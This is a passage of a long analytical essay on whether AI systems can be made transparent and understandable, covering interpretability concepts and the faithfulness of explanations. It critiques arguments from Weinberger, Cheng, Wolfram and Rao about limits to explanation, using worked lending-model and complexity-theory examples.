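# Can AI systems be made transparent enough for humans to understand, and would that change how they work?

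## What would it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

An AI system is transparent if people can inspect how it works, how it was made or how it is used. People have called for this kind of transparency since the 1970s, when lenders began to score borrowers by computer. Their demands are much harder to meet now because developers no longer write the rules that their most capable systems follow.

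An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems are learned models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted during training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likened training to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions for growth, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

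### Weights and activations

Nearly all of these models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual design as layers of simple processing units, called neurons, with each layer passing data to the next. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. During training, developers run examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then refine it with further training that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Useful internal patterns form during training. In an image model, for example, early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to faces, although nobody specified either.

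The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it handles one input, differ from one use to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out.

Anyone who has a model's weights, its network layout and enough hardware can run the model and look up any number in it. But the weights file contains no explanation of what any number is for. The developers cannot supply one either, because they design only the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produced.

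### One loan application, two models

A small invented case makes the difficulty concrete. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of facts about a borrower into a probability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. Suppose a lender uses three of the facts that FICO uses, and lends to anyone who scores 25 or more:

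score = 50 + 3 × (average age of accounts, in years) − 0.5 × (debt ratio, in per cent) − 10 × (late payments)

An applicant with six-year-old accounts, a debt ratio of 40 per cent and three late payments gets 50 + 18 − 20 − 30 = 18, and no loan. The lender can tell this person exactly what happened. Late payments cost 30 points, and with two of them instead of three the score would have been 28. (Some of these factors are also easy to game. A borrower can improve the debt ratio, Lipton observes, just by asking for a higher credit line.)

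A network with three neurons could do the same job. Each neuron multiplies the three facts by its own weights and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by one more weight, adds the three results plus 0.2, and approves the loan if the total is positive.

| | Age of accounts (decades) | Debt ratio (fraction) | Late payments (tens) | Constant | Weight in the output |
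|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.7 | −0.9 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Neuron B | −0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| Neuron C | 0.6 | 2.1 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Including the final 0.2, the entire model consists of sixteen numbers. For the same applicant as before, the inputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The activations are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.48, the output is −0.085, and the answer is again no.

Neuron A's value rises with older accounts and more late payments, and falls with more debt. Lending has no word for this combination. When neuron B is above zero, a late payment lowers the output despite the 2.2 in neuron A's row, because neuron B has a larger effect in the opposite direction. But for a borrower with fifteen-year-old accounts and a debt ratio of 10 per cent, neuron B is at zero, and a first late payment raises the output from 3.03 to 3.18. A lender would want to know this, and the table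 contains everything needed to work it out, but no single number in the table shows it.

With sixteen weights, a patient reader could find the oddity in an afternoon. Large models have billions.

### Lipton's three tests

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model's internal computation produces its output. Research that tries to increase it is also called interpretability. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers used the word without defining it, and proposed three separate things people might want from a readable model.

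*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's numbers in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own. *Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's original sense, means that people understand the training procedure well enough to predict how it will behave. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, such as the three-coefficient score, will settle on a single solution even with data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

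The lender's score passes all three tests. The small network passes the test of simulatability, since a person can work through it with pencil and paper, but fails the test of decomposability. A model's transparency depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Even a readable weight needs careful interpretation. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The −10 for each late payment likewise describes the lender's model, and may be a poor guide to how borrowers behave.

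Later writers often give algorithmic transparency another meaning. Belle and Papantonis, in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), define it as the ability to understand the procedure that leads to an output, as with a program that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly requires a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. Taken literally, this definition seems too broad, because every step in a giant network with published weights is arithmetic that can be inspected, just as in the three-neuron network. Large networks fall short most plainly on decomposability, and much of the research on reading them is a search for parts that do have a meaning.

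### Explanations, and whether they are faithful

Lipton remarks that humans pass none of the three tests. People still explain their decisions all the time, though the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. An explanation is an account meant to help someone make sense of an output, and it may not match the computation behind that output. The sociologist Elena Esposito uses this distinction to argue that a machine can be explained without being transparent.

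*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reviews research in philosophy and the social sciences suggesting that answers to "why" questions should be contrastive, selective and interactive. A refused applicant wants to know why the answer was no rather than yes, wants the one or two reasons that mattered, and may want to argue. A printout of sixteen weights doesn't help with any of this. In some fields the law also requires explanations. Amodei notes that it does for mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that work.

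An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

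An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. They also think it is unreasonable to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and so must fail for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

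Researchers still have no direct measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers one of the more practical proxies, which tests whether observers predict the model's behavior on related inputs better when they see its answer with the explanation than when they see the answer alone.

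We can apply that to the three-neuron network with the explanation "you were refused because of your late payments". An observer would predict that one fewer late payment might bring a loan, and it would, since the output rises to 0.21. For the borrower with fifteen-year-old accounts, the same explanation would lead the observer to predict a change in the wrong direction. The explanation is faithful near one applicant and misleading far from there. *Explaining Explanations in AI* expected little better of most methods available in 2018.

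### The mechanism, the making and the use

The discussion so far has been about inspecting the mechanism, the computation that turns an input into an output. People who ask for transparency often want to inspect something else. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) divides the subject into upstream, model-level and downstream transparency. Upstream transparency covers how a system is made, including its training data, computing resources and labour, while downstream transparency covers how it is used once an organisation has deployed it.

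A medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues shows why all of these matter. A model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a *lower* risk if they also had asthma. Someone inspecting the mechanism could discover that asthma lowers the estimate. It had this effect because the model was made from data in which patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. The model would have been dangerous if a hospital had used it to decide who needed urgent care, because the hospital would then have treated those patients less aggressively, making the estimate false.

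A developer can be open about one of these objects without being open about the others. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. By these definitions, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential publishers of open models, are "quite opaque". Publishing a system also doesn't ensure that people can understand it. According to Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI’s Black Box*, researchers sometimes call parts of a system a black box even when its algorithm, data and model are all public.

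### Reading, replacing and redesigning

Being open about an AI system's data or deployment does not change how the system computes, though it may change what developers build next. Whether making its mechanism transparent changes how it works depends on the method people use to understand it.

Reading a model means inspecting it without changing it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers worked out the method only afterwards, and their discovery did not change how the network computed its sums. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a recent tool for reading large models. One copy of a language model turns activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into text. Another copy tries to rebuild the activations from that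 text alone, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The model under study is a frozen copy, so this training does not change it. The text can be wrong and sometimes includes details that were never in the input.

It is unsettled how much of a neural network humans can come to understand. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers have shifted from their long-term aim of fully understanding networks to safety work expected to produce results sooner. A month earlier, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

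Reading a model's internal activity is different from using it to change the model's behavior. When Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of their models and amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Redesigning means training a model that is readable from the start, such as a small decision tree or the lender's three-coefficient score. This yields a different model, so it works differently. Experiments are needed to show whether it also works worse and whether people can in fact read it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

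Replacing means substituting a readable program for the learned one. The physicist Max Tegmark proposes doing this with verified code. A more common version is the substitute model, a simpler model that imitates a complex one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin observes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that what the field calls an explanation is usually a separate model of this kind, meant to replicate *most* of the original's behaviour.

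If people only consult the substitute while the original keeps running, the decisions stay the same, but the substitute may explain them inaccurately. If the substitute replaces the original, decisions change wherever the two disagree. Suppose the lender had written the three-coefficient score as a substitute for the network. Both refuse the applicant with three late payments, and both would approve the loan if there had been two. But they disagree on an applicant with one-year-old accounts, a debt ratio of 10 per cent and no late payments. The score is 48, well above the cutoff for approval, while the network's output is −0.145, a refusal.

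## Why would putting a learned model into readable rules cost it its function?

Some writers think a learned model is useful because training has found patterns that don't fit into rules a person could read. They conclude that replacing the model with readable rules, as in the lender's case, is bound to leave those patterns out.

### Weinberger on "artificially stupid" AI

The technology writer David Weinberger's *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018) considers how to get the most from machine learning without sacrificing its intelligence. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* summarises a longer version of the essay. People who build models by hand limit the variables to a set small enough to understand. Deep learning is worth using because it keeps the complexity and nuance that such models lose. Weinberger's *A Plea for Inexplicability*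 (2023) adds that learned models find significance in "sets of tiny relationships" and are sometimes complex because the world is.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can follow a model only if it has few variables.
2. Some patterns in the world consist of a great many small relationships, and a model that keeps only a few of them predicts less well.
3. If the law or a customer insists on models that people can follow, developers must leave most of those relationships out.
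4. So the demand makes some models worse.

Premise 2 is true of some tasks. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus, 2016) reports that in the pneumonia study with the misleading asthma pattern, neural networks were right more often than decision trees with readable rules, although the readable rules exposed the asthma problem. The same article describes an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate network because its staff could relate to the rules.

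Premise 3 is weaker because it holds only when people replace the model or train a simpler one, not when they read the existing model. Weinberger doesn't oppose interpretability research. In Weinberger's view, an explanation has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A complete account of a coin's fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa would have to include the air disturbed by nearby pigeons and the pull of distant stars, but nobody needs that much detail.

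### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes much further. The argument turns on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to reach the conclusions a specialist would reach. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
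3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the explainable part of a language model matches what expert systems achieved forty years ago, and that the valuable part is the part that can't be explained. Cheng still thinks interpretability research is useful because it can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

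Step 2 of Cheng's argument requires perfect faithfulness. Ordinary explanations don't have it, as Rudin also argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

The conclusion is also stronger than the six steps support. If the steps worked, they would prove that the rules leave out some of a model's ability, but not that they leave out everything valuable. The small network that learned clock arithmetic is a modest counterexample. Researchers managed to read the method it uses to produce the right sums, and producing those sums is the only valuable thing it does.

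### What the record of expert systems shows

Expert systems were the dominant approach to AI in the 1980s. Developers built them by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge as if-then rules for a computer to apply. According to Cheng, this worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method.

"Strictly weaker" is nonetheless too strong. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain, a diagnostic program from the 1980s, with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They used 36 difficult cases that, as far as they could tell, had never been published, and let each system list 25 possible diagnoses. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 26 cases, GPT-4 in 23 and Gemini in 21. These differences are not statistically significant, and the language models date from early 2024,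 so the result doesn't show how DXplain would compare with current ones. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that forty years of history had already settled the matter. Cheng's point about range is better supported. DXplain cannot read a case history, so physicians had to pick out the findings and translate them into its vocabulary, while the language models could use the text as written.

The main problem is in step 3, which counts every possible set of readable rules as an expert system, including rules that nobody has thought of yet. The expert systems that disappointed people in the 1980s mostly ran on rules that experts could state, so their failures are poor evidence about undiscovered rules.

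A soybean project from the same period shows how large the difference can be. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), built a program for 17 diseases with two alternative sets of rules. Plant pathologists stated one set. A computer derived the other from a few hundred diagnosed examples. On 340 cases, the experts' rules put the right disease first 71.8 per cent of the time, and the computer's rules 97.6 per cent. (The gap nearly closes if second and third suggestions count, at 96.9 against 100 per cent.)

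The computer's rules were readable too. One of its two tests for purple seed stain is that the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but normal in size. In a later project, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues reported in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application* (1986) that a program had learned rules as accurate as human experts in three areas of medicine.

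The soybean project shows that readable rules can do much better than the experts who were asked to supply them. But it covered only seventeen diseases, and the learning program started with background knowledge from experts, so the project doesn't show that readable rules could write an essay.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

Cheng explains why the experts' own rules were so poor by drawing on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of others. Medical students learn symptoms from a textbook but still have to learn diagnosis at the bedside.

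Applied to learned models, the argument would be:

1. Skilled people rely on cues that they cannot state.
2. Rules that they write down therefore leave those cues out.
3. A learned model picks the cues up from examples, so nobody has to state them.
4. Rewriting the model as rules would leave the cues out again.

Good evidence supports the first three steps. In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) had business students grade up to a hundred imaginary lecturers on four qualities, then write down the rules they had used. Fourteen students finished both parts. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each student's grades as a test. The students' own rules predicted these grades with a mean squared error of 1.27, compared with 0.32 for a neural network trained on the student's other grades. However, the participants were students, not experts, and they wrote only one version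 of their rules, whereas developers refine an expert system over a long time.

Language models may have a similar difficulty. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a model that had to work out a hidden rule from examples. On rules with terms such as "all" and "some", the model matched human accuracy when it only had to apply the rule, but did worse when it also had to state the rule.

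Step 4 doesn't follow, though, because other people can also describe a person's skill. Ben-David and Mandel also fitted a linear formula, of the same type as the lender's score, to each student's grades. Its error was 0.53, less than half that of the students' rules. The formula did worse than the network, but the difference was not statistically significant and came mostly from one student. So a short, readable formula captured much of what the students could not say about their own judgments.

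Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts behind a skill, and that "it may be possible to find out" how cyclists balance. His point in the essay is that people could ride before anyone found out. He also warns that performers ruin their performance when they turn their full attention to the details of a skill, as a batsman does by looking at the bat. Reading a model doesn't disrupt it in this way.

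### Can rules capture coupled variables?

Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules, however long, could capture the relationships involved in a skill like butchery, because rules are discrete and those relationships are continuous. The example is Cook Ding, a master butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the earlier force and angle. Every variable is a function of all the others. Cheng thinks the sociologist Harry Collins misses this obstacle when he argues that the physics of cycling is fully explicable and that people merely can't calculate fast enough to use it.

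A continuous function can still be readable. The lender's score changes smoothly with the debt ratio, and its formula fits on one line. A system whose variables are coupled can be readable too. Each planet's acceleration depends on the positions of all the others, and Newton's law of gravitation describes the relationship in a short equation. Cheng classes mathematical formulas among the discrete tools of human thought, so they ought to count as rules.

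The three-neuron network has coupled variables as well, since the effect of a late payment depends on the borrower's other facts. It is still possible to write the network out as rules without losing anything. Each neuron is either above zero or passes on zero, which makes at most eight combinations, and within each combination the output is a simple weighted sum. Two of the eight rules are:

- If A, B and C are all above zero, output = 0.413 × years − 0.0251 × debt ratio − 0.293 × late payments − 0.68.
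- If A and C are above zero and B is not, output = 0.229 × years + 0.0048 × debt ratio + 0.144 × late payments − 0.45.

Here "years" is the average age of the accounts, and the debt ratio is in per cent. The applicant with three late payments falls under the first rule and gets −0.085, exactly as before. The borrower with fifteen-year-old accounts falls under the second. The oddity that was so hard to see in the table of weights is now in plain view, because the sign in front of late payments is a plus. (More debt helps this borrower too.)

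The list of rules gets too long. Given enough inputs, a single layer of *n* such neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The list also has no structure, so the reader gets one case after another without any idea that covers many of them at once.

Many large models use smoother neurons, for which this method gives only approximate rules. But a model's program and weights are already a finite set of discrete rules that reproduces its behaviour exactly, because digital computers store each number with a limited number of digits and carry out one definite operation after another. Stephen Wolfram (2023), the physicist and software developer, notes that a neural network may need only eight bits per number, enough for 256 different values.

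So Cheng's reply is wrong about what rules can express. It may well be right about what a person could write down, read or use, but that is close to Collins's position on the bicycle.

### Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility

Wolfram has a different reason for expecting learned models to be hard to explain. A formula can give the time a falling coin takes to reach the ground without working out its position at each moment. Some processes, which Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, have no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what they do is to go through every step.

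The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which a short rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and its neighbours' colours. For some of these rules, the only way to find the thousandth row is to compute the 999 before it.

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), applies the idea to training:

1. An irreducible process has no general shortcut, and an explanation that people can grasp is a kind of shortcut.
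2. Training selects whatever computation happens to give the right results, and the computations it finds are typically irreducible.
3. A requirement that models be understandable would keep training away from those computations.
4. Without them, machine learning would probably not have had its successes.

The evidence comes from very small systems. In one experiment, Wolfram wanted a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps on a grid where each position follows one of two cellular automaton rules. A program switched the rule at one random position, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times. The program succeeded again and again, but most of its solutions had no recognisable mechanism and seemed just to "happen to work".

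These grids are another problem for Cheng, because nothing in them is continuous. Every cell has one of a few colours and every position has one of two rules, yet the results are still baffling.

They also pose a difficulty for Wolfram's own third and fourth premises. Wolfram points out that a person can easily construct a simple, understandable solution to the 50-step problem by placing the second rule at one well-chosen spot. Random changes normally don't find this solution. It is unknown whether the same is true of writing or translation, but a messy result from training doesn't prove that the task needed a messy solution.

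In the 2023 essay, Wolfram took ChatGPT's success as a sign that writing an essay is "computationally shallower" than people had believed. He also described a trade-off in which the easier a system is to train, the less sophisticated the computation it can do. The two essays are compatible, since training might produce a complicated computation for a shallow task. But if the task is shallow, the case for a simpler method seems stronger.

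Irreducibility would prevent people from using readable rules to foresee everything a model might do, but it is no reason to think that such rules don't exist. The rule of a cellular automaton is short enough to memorise, even when its long-run behaviour is unpredictable. Someone can therefore have a complete, readable statement of how a system works and still have to run it to see what it will do. Wolfram allows for one "important loophole", which is that every irreducible system has pockets where shortcuts exist. It is unclear how often those pockets coincide with anything people care about.

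### Does Gödel's theorem stop a model from explaining itself?

If people can't write the explanation, Cheng argues, a model can't either, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, has axioms that a machine could list and includes enough arithmetic, then there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. This is a limit on proof, and it doesn't show that a learned model can't be put into readable rules. A language model computes the next word without deriving theorems from axioms, and an account of how it does so doesn't have to settle every question in arithmetic.

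Self-description is in fact something that Gödel's proof relies on. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs so that statements about arithmetic could also be statements about the system itself. Programmers have a more homely example in programs that print their own complete source code. (Cheng also cites formal theorems about learning and about the length of explanations, which are separate results.)

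Cheng also objects that using a larger model to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, since someone would then have to explain the larger model. But people can check an explanation without knowing how the larger model produced it. They can use the rules to predict what the smaller model will do with new inputs, then see whether the predictions are right. A pathologist could test the computer's soybean rules the same way without knowing anything about the program that found them.

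In principle, a model could describe itself completely by listing its code and weights, but no person could use the description. Sarkar argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanation may never catch up as models grow, and that people may have to accept not having an explanation for every prediction of a brain-sized model. This limit comes from the length of the description and how much its readers can take in. A shorter description would help only if what it left out didn't matter for the purpose, and none of these arguments shows how much could be left out for a given model.

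## What do the mathematical limits on explanation prove?

Some functions provably have no explanation that is both short and complete. Two recent papers apply such proofs to AI, which strengthens the case for Cheng's conclusion that readable rules must leave something out. Both papers measure an explanation by its length. How much their results matter for a real model depends on how much regularity there is in what it has learned.

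### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times is long but has low complexity, because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses themselves.

The complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. For a learned model, f is the model's complete behaviour. The weights file and the code that runs it together make one program for f, so K(f) is at most their combined length and may be far smaller. The choice of programming language makes little difference to K(f), because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, whatever the function.

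Most objects have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than objects. Only 2ᵏ strings have exactly k bits, so fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs have k bits or less. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by c bits or more is below 2⁻ᶜ (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026), so fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

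No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) in general, and even proving that K(f) is large is hard. Finzi and colleagues cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above it. Yet nearly all long strings have a complexity above that limit. A large language model very probably has a high Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody can prove this about a particular model.

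### The complexity gap theorem

The computer scientist Shrisha Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function, g, that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to understand. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, the theorem states, then f and g must give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short:

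1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f for every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g is also a program for f.
3. So K(f) is no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

This is correct, but it nearly restates the definition. It also guarantees very little, since a single disagreement anywhere satisfies it.

### Three functions of twenty bits

A function that takes twenty bits and returns yes or no has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, so a full table of its outputs takes one bit for each. If someone fills in the table by tossing a coin for every entry, the shortest program for the function will almost certainly be about as long as the table.

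How well could a 1,000-bit explanation do? Any single explanation, chosen before the tosses, would match about half of the answers. By a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, its chance of beating half by t answers or more is at most e^(−2t²/2²⁰). There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ explanations to try. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of *any* of them beating half by 19,300 answers is below one in a million. So the best 1,000-bit explanation agrees with the function on only about 52 per cent of inputs. (A crude method gets most of the way there. Split the table into a thousand blocks, record the commoner answer in each, and the expected agreement is about 51.2 per cent.)

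The majority function has a table of the same size. It outputs yes if more than ten of the twenty bits are ones, and that one-line rule is a complete and perfectly faithful explanation.

An intermediate case is the majority function with 10,000 of its answers flipped at random. The shortest program that computes this function needs about 81,000 bits, nearly all of them to record which answers were flipped. The one-line majority rule is hundreds of times shorter and still gives the right answer for 99 per cent of inputs. A rule can therefore be much simpler than the function it approximates and still make few errors.

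Whether that remaining 1 per cent matters does not depend on complexity. For the pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low-risk, a short explanation that left out asthma might have matched the model's output for most patients while hiding its most dangerous feature. In another model, the exceptions might be harmless noise.

Rao also has a stronger theorem about random functions, which is false as stated. According to the theorem, an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table must be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that copied 60 per cent of the table and answered yes everywhere else would get half of the remaining 40 per cent right by luck, so it would be wrong for only 20 per cent of inputs. The proof's counting argument works only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, which is 189,000 bits here, but that is enough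 to show that random functions have no good short explanation.

Learned models are unlikely to be much like the random table. A useful model does well on cases that were not in its training data, so it must have learned some regularity, whereas the table's answers for some inputs can't help anyone predict its answer for a new one. The regularity might still take billions of bits to write down, and models also memorise facts that follow no pattern, so a real model is probably closer to the in-between case than to either extreme. Researchers would have to measure how much accuracy they lose by simplifying one.

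### Smooth functions

Many models produce a number instead of a yes or no, and small changes in the input change that number only slightly. A function is L-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For such a function with d inputs, each between 0 and 1, Rao proves that an explanation with error at most δ needs no more than about (L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ) bits, treating d as fixed.

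The construction divides the space of inputs into small cubes and records the function's value at the centre of each in a lookup table. With L = 1 and an error of 0.05, a function of three inputs needs 18 cubes along each side, or 5,832 in total. A function of twenty inputs needs 45 along each side, or about 10³³ in total.

Rao's construction shows that a table of this size is enough for an accurate explanation, but not that it is necessary. It therefore doesn't establish Rao's conclusion that accurate explanations of models with many inputs must be exponentially long. The average of twenty numbers, for example, is a smooth function that can be explained without 10³³ cubes. Rao's own lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For the twenty-input example, it is roughly 86 bits, ignoring constants, and even that can't apply to every smooth function, since a constant function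 is smooth.

However, a different argument shows that some smooth functions do need exponentially long explanations. We can build one by dividing the twenty-input space into about 10¹⁹ cubes, 9 along each side, and putting a small bump in the middle of each, with a coin toss deciding whether it points up or down. The bumps can be 0.056 high without breaking the smoothness limit, so an explanation accurate to 0.05 has to get the direction of every bump right. As with the random table, the explanation therefore has to record the result of every coin toss, about 10¹⁹ of them.

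The limit is less severe for real data, which rarely fill the whole space of possible inputs. In Rao's example, a model has 1,000 inputs, but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. If the explanation only has to be accurate on average for such data, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

### Local and global explanations

A global explanation covers every input, while a local one covers only inputs close to a particular case. Near that case, a local explanation can always do at least as well as a global one of the same length, because the global explanation could serve as the local one.

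Rao goes further and claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof establishes this for neighbourhoods so small that a single constant value is accurate enough throughout. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the neighbourhood into pieces and uses a program that looks up the value for each piece, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

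In the three-neuron lending network, such a neighbourhood can be smaller than a single late payment. Near the applicant with three late payments, each late payment changes the output by 0.293, so the explanation "the output is about −0.085" is accurate to within 0.05 only if the number of late payments changes by less than about a sixth of a payment. An applicant can't use it to find out what one fewer late payment would have done. The weighted sum that holds around this applicant does answer that question and is still short, but only because the network happens to follow a simple formula there.

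Local explanations can also be harder to find than global ones. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) measured this difficulty by computing time. They studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that settle the answer whatever values the other inputs take. If all twenty inputs to a majority function are ones, any eleven of them settle the answer, so there are 167,960 equally small local reasons. A global sufficient reason has to settle the answer in every case, and only the full set of twenty inputs does that.

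For linear models such as the lender's score, a computer can find the smallest local reason quickly, but no fast general method exists for finding the smallest global one, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. For decision trees, the smallest global reason is easier to find than the smallest local one. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one global reason has nothing superfluous in it, so a program can find it by testing the inputs one at a time and dropping any that never matter, which is quick in a tree. The smallest local reason, however, may be one of exponentially many alternatives. In neural networks, too, the smallest local reason is harder to find than the smallest global one.

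These results concern the *smallest* reason. An applicant might be happy with a slightly longer one. For a decision tree, a program can quickly find a local reason with no unnecessary parts, even if a smaller one exists.

### Can the law require the impossible?

Rao argues from the complexity gap theorem that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao reasons that people can take in only so much complexity. If capabilities are unrestricted, some models will exceed that limit, and any explanation of them simple enough for people to understand must contain errors.

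The argument depends on what counts as negligible. Rao's proof uses worst-case error, the largest error on any input. By this measure, if a model answers only yes or no, an explanation that is wrong on one input in a million scores as badly as one that is always wrong. If the model's output can be any number, the proof's lower bound on the error falls to zero, because there is always another possible output arbitrarily close to the right one. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap grows between the model's complexity and what people can grasp, but the size of that gap doesn't appear in the bound.

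Capability is also different from complexity. A table of coin-toss results is as complex as a table of its size can be, but it can't perform any task.

So regulators can't get an explanation of every possible model that is both short and right for every input, but they probably haven't asked for one. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain contradictory demands, because it requires "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret a system's output while the system stays accurate. But that wording doesn't require a short program that reproduces every output.

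Rao's practical advice is better than the impossibility claim and doesn't depend on that claim. A rule about explanations should specify how complex they may be, how much error is acceptable and which inputs they have to cover. Riskier uses should have stricter limits on error. An auditor and a refused applicant may need different explanations of the same model.

### Adding the model's performance

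The complexity gap theorem makes no reference to whether the model is any good. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add this to the picture. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, meaning that no short program can work out the right answers from the questions.
- The model performs well, meaning that it gives the right answers a high probability.
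- The explanation is short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use it to compute, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability the model gives to every possible answer.

For a question x with the right answer y, their inequality is:

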